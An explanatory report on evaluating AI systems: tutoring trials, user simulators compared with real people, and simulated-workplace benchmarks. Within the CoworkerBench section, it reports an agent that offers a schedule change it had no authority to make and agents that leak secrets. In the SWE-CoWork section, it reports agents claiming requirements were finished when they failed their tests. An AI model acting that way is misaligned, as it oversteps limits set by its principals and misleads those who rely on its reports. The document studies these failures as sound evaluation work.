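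Oreopoulos and Low note that the students' gains match what earlier research found for Khan Academy practice without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes a larger figure from the same paper, 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year. That is a fair estimate of the program's effect on those students, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor contributed to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found similar behavior in younger children. Nearly half of those left to use an AI reading tutor on their own never used it.

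Tests of tutoring usually don't measure whether students will ask for help, because somebody has already started the conversation. Google had evaluators assess how well its LearnLM models guide students and correct mistakes, and the evaluators clearly preferred LearnLM's teaching. *StudentBench* (2026) gave people one-hour lessons for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, and found that AI tutors produced the same gains as human tutors. Even if both results are right, we can learn little from them about how well AI tutoring would work for a twelve-year-old who is reluctant to ask for help.

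The university result is the most worrying and the least certain. Liu and colleagues found the drop of 0.37 by comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with the tutor were also much less active in the course's online system, by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have replaced useful exercises and discussions. Final grades often reward participation as well as knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much less these students learned.

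AI tutors can help university students as well as school students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors in that trial designed the AI tools for their own classes, and most of the exams were supervised and on paper.

### Better work with AI, and then an exam without it

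Students can score higher when working with AI without learning more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a course on mathematical proofs that randomly assigned 75 students to get an AI system early and 78 to get it later. The early group handed in better homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5. After adjustment for earlier exam results, the later group was ahead by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

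In a companion experiment to the Tennessee trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), more than 6,000 students practiced math with or without AI help. Those with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the help made students more accurate on the next question, but the benefit on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

How students use an AI assistant seems to matter a great deal. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a trial at a university in Chile in which every student could use the same course assistant. Encouraging students to use it did not improve their midterm results. Any benchmark score for the assistant would have been the same before the final exam, but this time some students got advice on using it to work through problems step by step and check their reasoning. Their exam results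 rose by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly on open questions that require reasoning.

### A tool, a group and a moment

The Chilean trial could isolate the effect of the advice because the tool and the students stayed the same. Most of the other trials can't isolate a single factor in this way. The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials differed in the model, the age of the students, the teacher's role, the length of the trial and what the comparison group did instead, and any of these could explain why one gain was larger. The 16 developers were a particular group working on particular projects, so their slowdown is weak evidence of how AI would affect a beginner building a first website.

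The tools also change during a trial. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro before the last three weeks in Sierra Leone. The biology participants got GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 partway through their eight weeks. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo in January 2026 so that it opened by default, and has since redesigned it to join in during practice without being asked.

The models are usually old by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst that newer models could do. A poor result from an old model is weak evidence about a new one, but the causes of that result may persist even after the numbers are out of date. A better model will not by itself make a student ask for help, although it could well reduce the time a developer spends cleaning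 up bad code.

These trials also provide almost no evidence on whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because they compare people with and without AI. Participants in the biology trial could switch between models, so the researchers can't tell which model helped most. *StudentBench* avoids this problem by randomly assigning students to one of 13 AI tutors, without telling them which model they have, and by adding new tutors as they come out. However, its lessons last only an hour. Using the same design over a school term would show whether the tutors that do better in a single lesson still do better when students can ignore them.

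## Simulated users compared with real ones

Trials with people take so long that the models are often out of date before the results appear. Many interactive tests instead use a user simulator, which costs a few cents per conversation. Researchers have checked how well simulators work by having people do the same tasks.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. The agent works for an invented online shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks). It gets a written policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

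In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts and process the return.

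After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the one that the correct actions would produce, and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The wording doesn't otherwise matter. The check only works if each instruction allows a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. It can still miss violations. An agent that processed the return without asking Mei to confirm it would break the shop's policy and pass.

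A shop also needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of k independent runs. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k of its successes divided by the number of ways to pick k of its runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

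The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For a task with 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, and pass^8 is zero.

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8). So it could do some tasks quite reliably and was inconsistent mostly on the others.

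### Letting the user act

The customers in τ-bench can only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user a mock phone with 30 tools, including one that switches airplane mode on and off. The agent can change the customer's account but not the phone's settings, so it has to talk the customer through the repair.

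Barres and colleagues also tested the agent without a user, giving it control of the phone and a written summary of the problem. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a user instead. Some of that drop may come from the agent having to find out what the problem was, which the summary had already described.

The phone also made the simulated user more reliable. A simulated user that can check the phone's status bar has less reason to make something up. Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop conversations, compared with 16% of the phone conversations. The mistakes made the task impossible for any agent in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop conversations and 6% of the phone conversations.

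### The same tasks with 451 people

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the US to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

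The researchers combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behavior: style, sharing of information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rate with people to its success rate with the simulator at each level of difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that people and the simulator give the agent.

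The researchers build each behavior score from simple measures. For each one, they compare the value for real users with the value for simulated users by dividing twice the smaller value by the sum of the two. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 0.48, or 48 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, so 92.7 is a more realistic maximum than 100. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family.

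The table gives one large difference for each kind of behavior.

| Behavior | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

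Simulators don't all err in the same direction. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages. The last row is also weak evidence about errors, because the software searched all messages for phrases such as "let's try", whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The human user typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", which led to an authentication error, and took eight turns in all. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

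The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. It did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

The participants often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong lamp. The check can also be wrong, because it can reject a solution that a customer would have been happy with.

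Simulated users can't settle such disagreements. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and its responses indicated more willingness to use the agent again. *GAUGE* (2026) tested two simulators from different companies and reports that, with both, signs of user satisfaction were common in conversations where the agent had failed.

### Differences between groups of people

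In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulator represents some customers better than others. They recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do tasks from the τ-bench shop with a GPT-4o agent.

In the first test, the same agent did all the shop tasks with each of four simulators. Its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies tested their agents with different simulators, that nine-point difference could easily be mistaken for progress.

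For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They took three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

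How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first error. An agent with a 25% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about 24% of the time, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. Task selection is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, although with only three tasks per level, chance could have had a large effect.

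In the US, White participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. The gap persisted after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI, but the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

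The simulator also predicted real users' success less accurately for some groups than for others. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and real success at each level of difficulty and averaged the gaps. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates themselves did not differ clearly between countries.

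Simulation also changed who seemed to be at fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with real users, where the user was usually the cause. A developer who studied only simulated failures might work on the agent's use of tools and miss that customers often misunderstand the agent.

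### How far the studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people and that the agent usually did better with them overall. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance by as much as 14 points in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study and by about 5 points for the US participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study (50.0% with simulated customers against 45.2% with people). Testing with simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial also overestimated performance.

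But we can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a few points from each one, because the simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and too low for the hardest tasks. The studies also used different agents and tasks. The 50.0% is partly a product of the design, because it is the average of six evenly spaced levels.

Another weakness of both studies is that their participants were acting out somebody else's shopping problem. Real customers know what they bought and care about getting their money back, so they might make fewer mistakes and be angrier than these participants.

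### Simulators that leak or invent information

Checking whether a simulator follows its own instructions costs less than comparing it with people. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the newer version of τ-bench, always with an agent running on GPT-5.5. For each task, a language model wrote criteria from the customer's hidden instruction, then judged whether the simulated customer had met them.

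The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on who played the customer. The simulated customer broke at least one of its rules in 24.4% of the successful conversations.

The simulated customer's most common error was giving information too early. The instructions say to wait until the agent asks, but one simulator began a conversation by giving its name and phone number. Such errors lowered success by only about 4 points on average, but they made the task easier, and the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. An agent could therefore get full marks without showing that it knows what to ask.

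Other simulators invented facts. In one conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another, it celebrated that a picture message had gone through, though nothing showed that it had. Giving the simulated user a phone therefore reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

More expensive models did not reliably do better. Gemma-31B met all its criteria in 84.5% of conversations for less than two cents each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% for about 18 cents each. The judge also made mistakes, finding nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 conversations where, according to the tool records, the simulated customer skipped a required action.

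Jain and Sandhu stress that they measure how well a simulator obeys its instructions, not how realistic it is. A real customer may well give a phone number in the first sentence, so a simulator that never does could score perfectly yet be less like a person.

### Can training make simulators more human?

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

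Other researchers train simulators on real conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues did this with their User Language Models and found that assistants performed substantially worse with the more realistic users. However, a lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic. UserLM-8B, a model of this kind, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

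In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a simulator earns a reward when a judge can't tell its message from the real user's. A language model judged its simulators' messages more human-like than those produced by other training methods. Without this training, GPT-5 was not much better than a small model, so general ability seems to help little here either. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings of the assistant matched people's ratings better than those of simulators that had only been told how to act. The comparison covered 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing.

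Developers also use simulators to train agents, as *MIMESIS* (2026) describes, which makes their realism more important. An agent that practices with simulated customers who volunteer every detail has little incentive to learn to ask questions.

### Can simulators tell which agent is better?

Defenders of simulation usually argue that a test can score agents too high or too low and still rank them correctly. A simulator can also repeat the same task hundreds of times, as pass^k requires, which no human participant would tolerate. Running all the τ²-bench tasks once cost about $40 in 2025.

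Neither of the τ-bench studies with people can test this defense, because each used only one agent with its participants. The best support for it comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile. The simulation ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, and its overall preference scores had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs.

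The simulator was much worse at predicting individual preferences than the overall ranking of the chatbots. It picked the same favorite as the real participant in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings identified the same favorite as their rankings in 68.8% of cases. The simulator was also strongly biased toward the first chatbot in its prompt, ranking it best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. This didn't change the overall ranking because the researchers had shuffled the chatbots, so the bias affected all four equally.

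The conversations also developed differently. With real users, when either the user or the chatbot became more flattering, the other tended to follow. With simulated users, the chatbot became less flattering after the user became more flattering. A simulation can therefore get the ranking right but the feedback loop wrong, which matters if the loop is what causes harm, as it might be for a chatbot that talks to lonely people.

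Simulators did less well in a study with more agents and longer tasks. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps and games with an agent's help. Six simulators worked with nine agents in the users' place. The researchers ranked the agents by how the simulated users reacted to their work, then compared this ranking with real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

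The most accurate simulated ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, with 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator with the highest combined score for realism and ranking had a correlation of 0.44, with 10 pairs in the wrong order. MIMESIS-9B, which was trained on human conversations, scored lowest for ranking. A language model classified all the reactions, so the ranking from real users also contains some error.

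One session shows how a simulator can miss a difference between agents. The user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only text prompts for generating them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

A simulator could score high on a realism measure such as the User-Sim Index and still be unfair to some agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to favor one agent or approve broken work. The behavioral part of the index detected none of the ten. The four existing evaluation methods they tried also failed to detect the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks.

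### What simulation can show without people

A test with a simulated user can show that an agent is capable of a particular failure. If the agent refunds the wrong order after a clear request, that is a real failure even though the user was simulated, provided that someone has checked the conversation for mistakes by the simulated user. A test without failures is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, because a polite and well-organized simulated customer may never trigger the problem.

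Simulation can also show that an agent is inconsistent, or that it does worse when it has to guide someone than when it can act alone. It is good for catching large changes between versions of the same agent. If a new version scores 20 points lower with several simulators, the developer can tell that something is wrong without recruiting customers. A three-point lead with one simulator is weaker evidence, because changing the simulator can move a score by 9 or even 15 points.

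Researchers still need to test agents with people before claiming how often an agent will succeed with customers, which of two similar agents customers would prefer, or which customers an agent serves badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every subject area to check whether the ranking stays the same.

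## Tests in simulated workplaces

A customer in τ-bench deals with one agent, and a written policy limits what the agent may do. In an office, one colleague may have the figures, another may have to approve the decision, and a third may want a different decision. Some newer tests therefore give an agent a job in a simulated company, usually with language models playing its colleagues.

### Technical and organizational difficulty

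In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues contrast organizational difficulty, which comes from depending on other people, with technical difficulty, which is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act.

The main example is a human resources employee who has to determine the official service dates of a group of employees after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may contradict each other, some information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first. A benchmark question that supplied all the facts would test only the calculation.

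A task can be hard in one way and easy in the other. An engineer with a complete specification can solve a very complex problem alone. A nurse can easily give a routine dose of medicine, but only after a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. Having many colleagues doesn't make a task organizationally hard if they can all work separately.

Barres and colleagues divide the organizational side of work into six dimensions. To see how well existing benchmarks cover them, they had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from two public indices, from highlighted or award-winning conference papers, and from AI companies' reports on their own models. A benchmark "claims" a dimension if its paper makes that dimension part of the tasks, the environment or the scoring. The model had to support every such label with a quotation.

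| Dimension | What it covers | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Information structure | Who has the necessary knowledge, and whether sources agree | 66 (13%) |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want different things | 44 (8%) |
| Temporal structure | When things have to happen, and in what order | 34 (7%) |
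| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 (5%) |
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other work | 19 (4%) |
| Any of the six | | 118 (23%) |

Even benchmarks described as testing a dimension often cover little of it. Of the 66 described as testing information structure, 25 require the agent to reconcile contradictory material it already has, and only 4 include colleagues who have information it needs. Coverage is improving, though. Only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 is described as testing any of the six dimensions, compared with a third of those from 2026.

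The audit relies on what the papers describe, so it can miss features of the tasks. It also covers only prominent benchmarks. Among 523 conference papers whose benchmarks looked organizational or involved games, 77% claimed at least one dimension. Tests of this kind therefore exist, but developers rarely report them.

Ordinary benchmarks could still predict organizational work well, and checking that requires a test of such work.

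### How CoworkerBench controls a workday

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces where the technical work is easy and the difficulty lies in dealing with colleagues. Each of the 100 tasks is a working day in one of 60 occupations. The agent starts with a job title, a name, an address and a folder of background material, but no list of things to do. Some work is already in its inbox, and more arrives by mail and chat during the day. Language models play 482 colleagues, who have their own roles, authority and goals.

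The software lets a simulated colleague act only when something the agent sends or changes reaches them, or when the task's script triggers them. If colleagues could act at any time, every run would be a different test. A model generates most of what a colleague says, but the script fixes some lines. A run doesn't count if a scripted event doesn't happen as written.

The simulated clock moves only when the agent acts or chooses to wait. Each turn advances the clock by 30 simulated seconds for every model, so a model can't miss a deadline just because its servers are slow. In Gaia2, a benchmark whose clock runs while the model is writing, removing that delay raised one model's success on urgent tasks from 0.0% to 34.4%.

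When the day ends, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the language model that also plays the colleagues, grades the run against a list of checks. Each check is one thing the agent had to do or avoid doing, and a run passes only if it passes every check. There are 566 checks across all tasks.

Barres and colleagues required each check to cite a source, such as a contract or an email, from which the agent could have learned what was expected. A reference workday had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong versions of each task had to fail the checks written for them. Human reviewers then read the tasks together with agents' runs and found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews. A separate quality-control team judged the checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings, and the researchers reworded the ones it called unfair.

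The grader agreed with human reviewers on 93.1% of rulings, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other (90.4%). After discussion, two reviewers agreed about every check on 150 runs. The grader got eight of these runs wrong, each time by passing a run that should have failed, so the published success rates may be a little too high.

### An offer the agent had no right to make

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a TV station. A network broadcast displaces *Football Weekly*, a local show that matters to one of the station's advertisers. The advertiser writes to ask whether the show is still on at 9:00, because a booster club is gathering to watch it. Her contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the station to arrange any replacement through the general sales manager. The agent may tell her that the show won't air at 9:00 and that someone will be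 in touch, but it may not suggest a new time until the sales manager has agreed to it in writing.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the benchmark, did this task three times.

| Run | Checks passed | Offered a new time without approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 12 | Yes | Fail |
| 2 | 12 of 12 | No | Pass |
| 3 | 11 of 12 | Yes | Fail |

In the first run, the advertiser replied as if the new slot were available. The agent later wrote that no date was confirmed, but she had already received the offer. The agent also failed to send her a later update, and it gave a colleague a plan that cut back the news without the news director's agreement. In the third run, the agent's only mistake was the early offer.

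The agent could write an email about a schedule change, but it failed because it sent the email before it was allowed to, which changed what the advertiser expected. Checking only the final schedule would have missed this failure.

Other models missed the problem too. The researchers gave five models records of finished workdays, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Each model judged each of the two failed days three times, and all 30 answers were yes. In 19 of those answers, the model described the offer and approved of it. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the slot was "hers to schedule", although the contract required the sales manager's agreement. Across 446 runs by five agents, four of the five models rejected fewer than half of the failed runs.

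When given the checks, GPT-6.2 Astra agreed with the benchmark's grader in 178 of 180 gradings. The comparison is rough because the runs were different, but it suggests that models can apply these standards when told about them. An employer might therefore prevent some of these errors by stating the limits of the job. This would help less where the limits change from case to case, or where nobody has thought to write them down.

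### Where the agents failed

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of its runs. Across three runs per task, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. The other 34.0% had mixed results, so a buyer who had watched one successful run on any of those tasks would have had too much confidence in the agent.

On average, the eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. They did worst on organizational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret or raising a colleague's mistake privately, and passed 61.3% of those. The most common error on these checks was revealing a secret while refusing to share it.

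These numbers show that an agent can do the technical part of a job well and still fail at the job. The three strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of their failures on tasks that had both kinds of check. The numbers don't show that organizational work is generally harder for AI than technical work, because the researchers deliberately chose easy technical work.

More reasoning before each action reduced agents' failures to do something required by 30%, but reduced actions they shouldn't have taken by only 10%. In one of three statistical tests, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

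### What the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts

Barres and colleagues compared these results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Across nine models, the index had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of runs passed. This is good evidence that model rankings transfer, since most of the benchmarks behind the index involve no colleagues. However, the models' success rates ranged from about 18% to 68%, and a high correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence of which of two similar models is better.

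For the 36 checks on keeping confidences, the correlation was only 0.30 across 15 models, compared with 0.87 for all the other checks. The three strongest agents did fail fewer of these checks (31.4%) than the three weakest (48.2%), but a law firm could not rely on the index to find the most discreet model.

This second result is less secure than the first. The researchers singled out confidences after looking at 22 different skills, although the result held up in a test that allowed for this choice. When they left out the four models they had used to select tasks and those models' two successors, the gap between the two correlations fell from 0.57 to 0.31. With only nine models, a gap that small could be due to chance. Human reviewers and the grader also agreed less often on confidences (81.7%) than on other checks (93.6%). But each model's failure rate on one half of these tasks predicted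 its rate on the other half fairly well, so the low correlation is not just noise. It is a good reason to test discretion separately, but it doesn't prove that discretion is unrelated to general capability.

Even where the overall ranking carries over, it may not hold for a particular job. Across individual tasks, two models' success rates had an average correlation of only 0.37 after a correction for noise. How well a model suited a task explained 36.5% of the variation in success, while the models' overall strength explained 18.3%. A lower-ranked model could easily be better at the one job a company needs done. Success also depends on a model's settings, although the index gives Claude Opus 5.5 a single number. It passed 20.2% of runs at low reasoning effort and 47.0% at its highest.

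There is also some evidence on whether progress on benchmarks carries over. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of runs, so OpenAI's best result more than tripled in seven months. But the progress was uneven. The three weakest agents failed to finish the work 5.4 times as often as the three strongest, while they leaked private information only 1.7 times as often. Forecasts of how soon agents could work unsupervised, if based on benchmark progress, might therefore be right about agents' ability to finish the work but too optimistic about their ability to protect private information.

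### Professionals in the same jobs

A success rate of 50% means little unless we know how people would do. The researchers had 54 US professionals in business and financial operations take the agent's place on 36 of the tasks, with the same simulated colleagues and the same grader. The table covers the 186 workdays that can be compared check by check. The person had an AI assistant on 126 of them.

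| Checks passed | Professionals | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The comparison favors the agents. The people were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while each agent turn took 30 simulated seconds no matter how much the agent read. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as a minimum. Even so, the average agent, which led by a wide margin on technical checks, had no lead on discretion and fairness.

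In one part of the study, 21 people did the same eight tasks, half of them with the assistant. Without it, they passed 6.2% of workdays. Despite this low pass rate, the participants mostly thought the checks were reasonable. They rated the workdays 3.8 out of 5 for realism on average, and said that in their own jobs they would have met, or probably met, 204 of the 286 missed checks they were asked about. But they judged their own work poorly, overestimating their scores by an average of 27 points, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores.

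Better evidence comes from 79 cases in which a participant insisted that they had done what a check required. The researchers reviewed the records and found that the grader was right in 43 cases, partly right in 30 and wrong in 2. In the other 4, the check was unfair to a person following instructions. Unfair checks therefore explain little of the low human score. The fast clock and the unfamiliar company probably explain more.

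The assistant, which ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, raised the share of workdays that people passed to 24.4%. GPT-6 Astra working alone at its highest effort met more of the individual checks than people with the assistant did (70.0% against 59.6%), but passed only 8.6% of its runs on the same tasks. People seem to have caught some of the errors that would have made the workday fail, whereas in the Oxford medical trial they failed to benefit from much of what the model knew. However, the researchers had chosen eight tasks that models mostly fail through poor judgment, which gave people an unusually good chance to help.

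### Simulated colleagues, selected tasks and a commercial interest

The colleagues in CoworkerBench are language models, which may be more patient or cooperative than people. When two other models played the colleagues on 30 tasks, none of the three agents tested showed a clear change in success rate. But the test could have missed changes of 6 to 14 points, and comparing language models with each other can't show how agents would do among people. Participants found the simulated colleagues terser and more formal than real ones. The colleagues also never talk among themselves unless the script or the agent prompts it, and each task lasts only one day, so an agent never has to ask for help the next day from colleagues it has annoyed.

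The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for transfer of level. AI programming agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four models had failed at least once. All four had failed 46 of them. We therefore can't conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra would get through only half of ordinary workdays reliably. The true share could be much higher, because the selection removed days that all four models handled without trouble. The selection may also have put those four models at a disadvantage against the others.

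Mercor, the company that built CoworkerBench, also has a commercial interest. It sells evaluation data to AI developers and benefits if they believe that existing benchmarks miss something important. Two of its researchers, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, worked on both CoworkerBench and *Harder Than the Task*, which argues that such tests are needed. However, the code and all 100 tasks are public, so others can check the results. The correlation of 0.93 also goes against Mercor's interest, because it suggests that a buyer could get much of the same ranking from existing benchmarks.

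### A software company with 26 colleagues

SWE-CoWork also puts agents in a simulated company, but gives them hard technical work. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes 101 programming assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues who know different and sometimes conflicting parts of what the software has to do. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether the code now works, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

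Much of the gap between 63% and 8% could come from the scoring rather than the difficulty of working with other people. If an assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete 6% of assignments (0.63^6). Faisal also reports results from Stripe Evals, which tests programming agents on payment systems. The average score there was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

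In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues knew. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, the models' test scores rose by about 16 points, which is a reasonable estimate of how much having to ask colleagues had lowered them.

But the share of completed assignments didn't rise. If each assignment had six independent parts, an increase in the success rate per part from 63% to 79% would have raised the share completed from 6% to 24%. The errors therefore can't be spread evenly, and most assignments probably contain something that the models get wrong even when they know exactly what to build. The agents also checked their work too little, since 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. The 8% figure is good evidence that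 these agents can't yet finish such assignments alone, but weak evidence that their colleagues are the reason.

ORGWorld, another test of agents as coworkers in a company, uses simulated colleagues whose behavior its designers scripted in advance, according to Barres and colleagues. Scripting makes it easier to give every agent the same test, and it also keeps the colleagues from making up facts, which is a problem with simulated customers. But scripted colleagues can react only in ways the designers expected, so they may have no reply if an agent makes an unforeseen offer.

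### When the agent has to find the right files

Besides dealing with colleagues' reactions, an employee has to find the relevant documents among many others, while a typical benchmark gives an agent only the few it needs. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They used a real pharmaceutical company's records to build a simulated one, and two experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the real company. In one condition, the agent got all of the hundreds of files that an employee in that job could see. In the other, it got only the files that one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine.

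Agents met 76.7% of the scoring criteria when given only the files experts had selected, and 68.0% when given all the files. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files, but for only 72.8% with all the files. When they had read the evidence, they met about the same share of the criteria in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%). The lower score with all the files therefore seems to come from failing to find the evidence, not from being distracted by irrelevant files.

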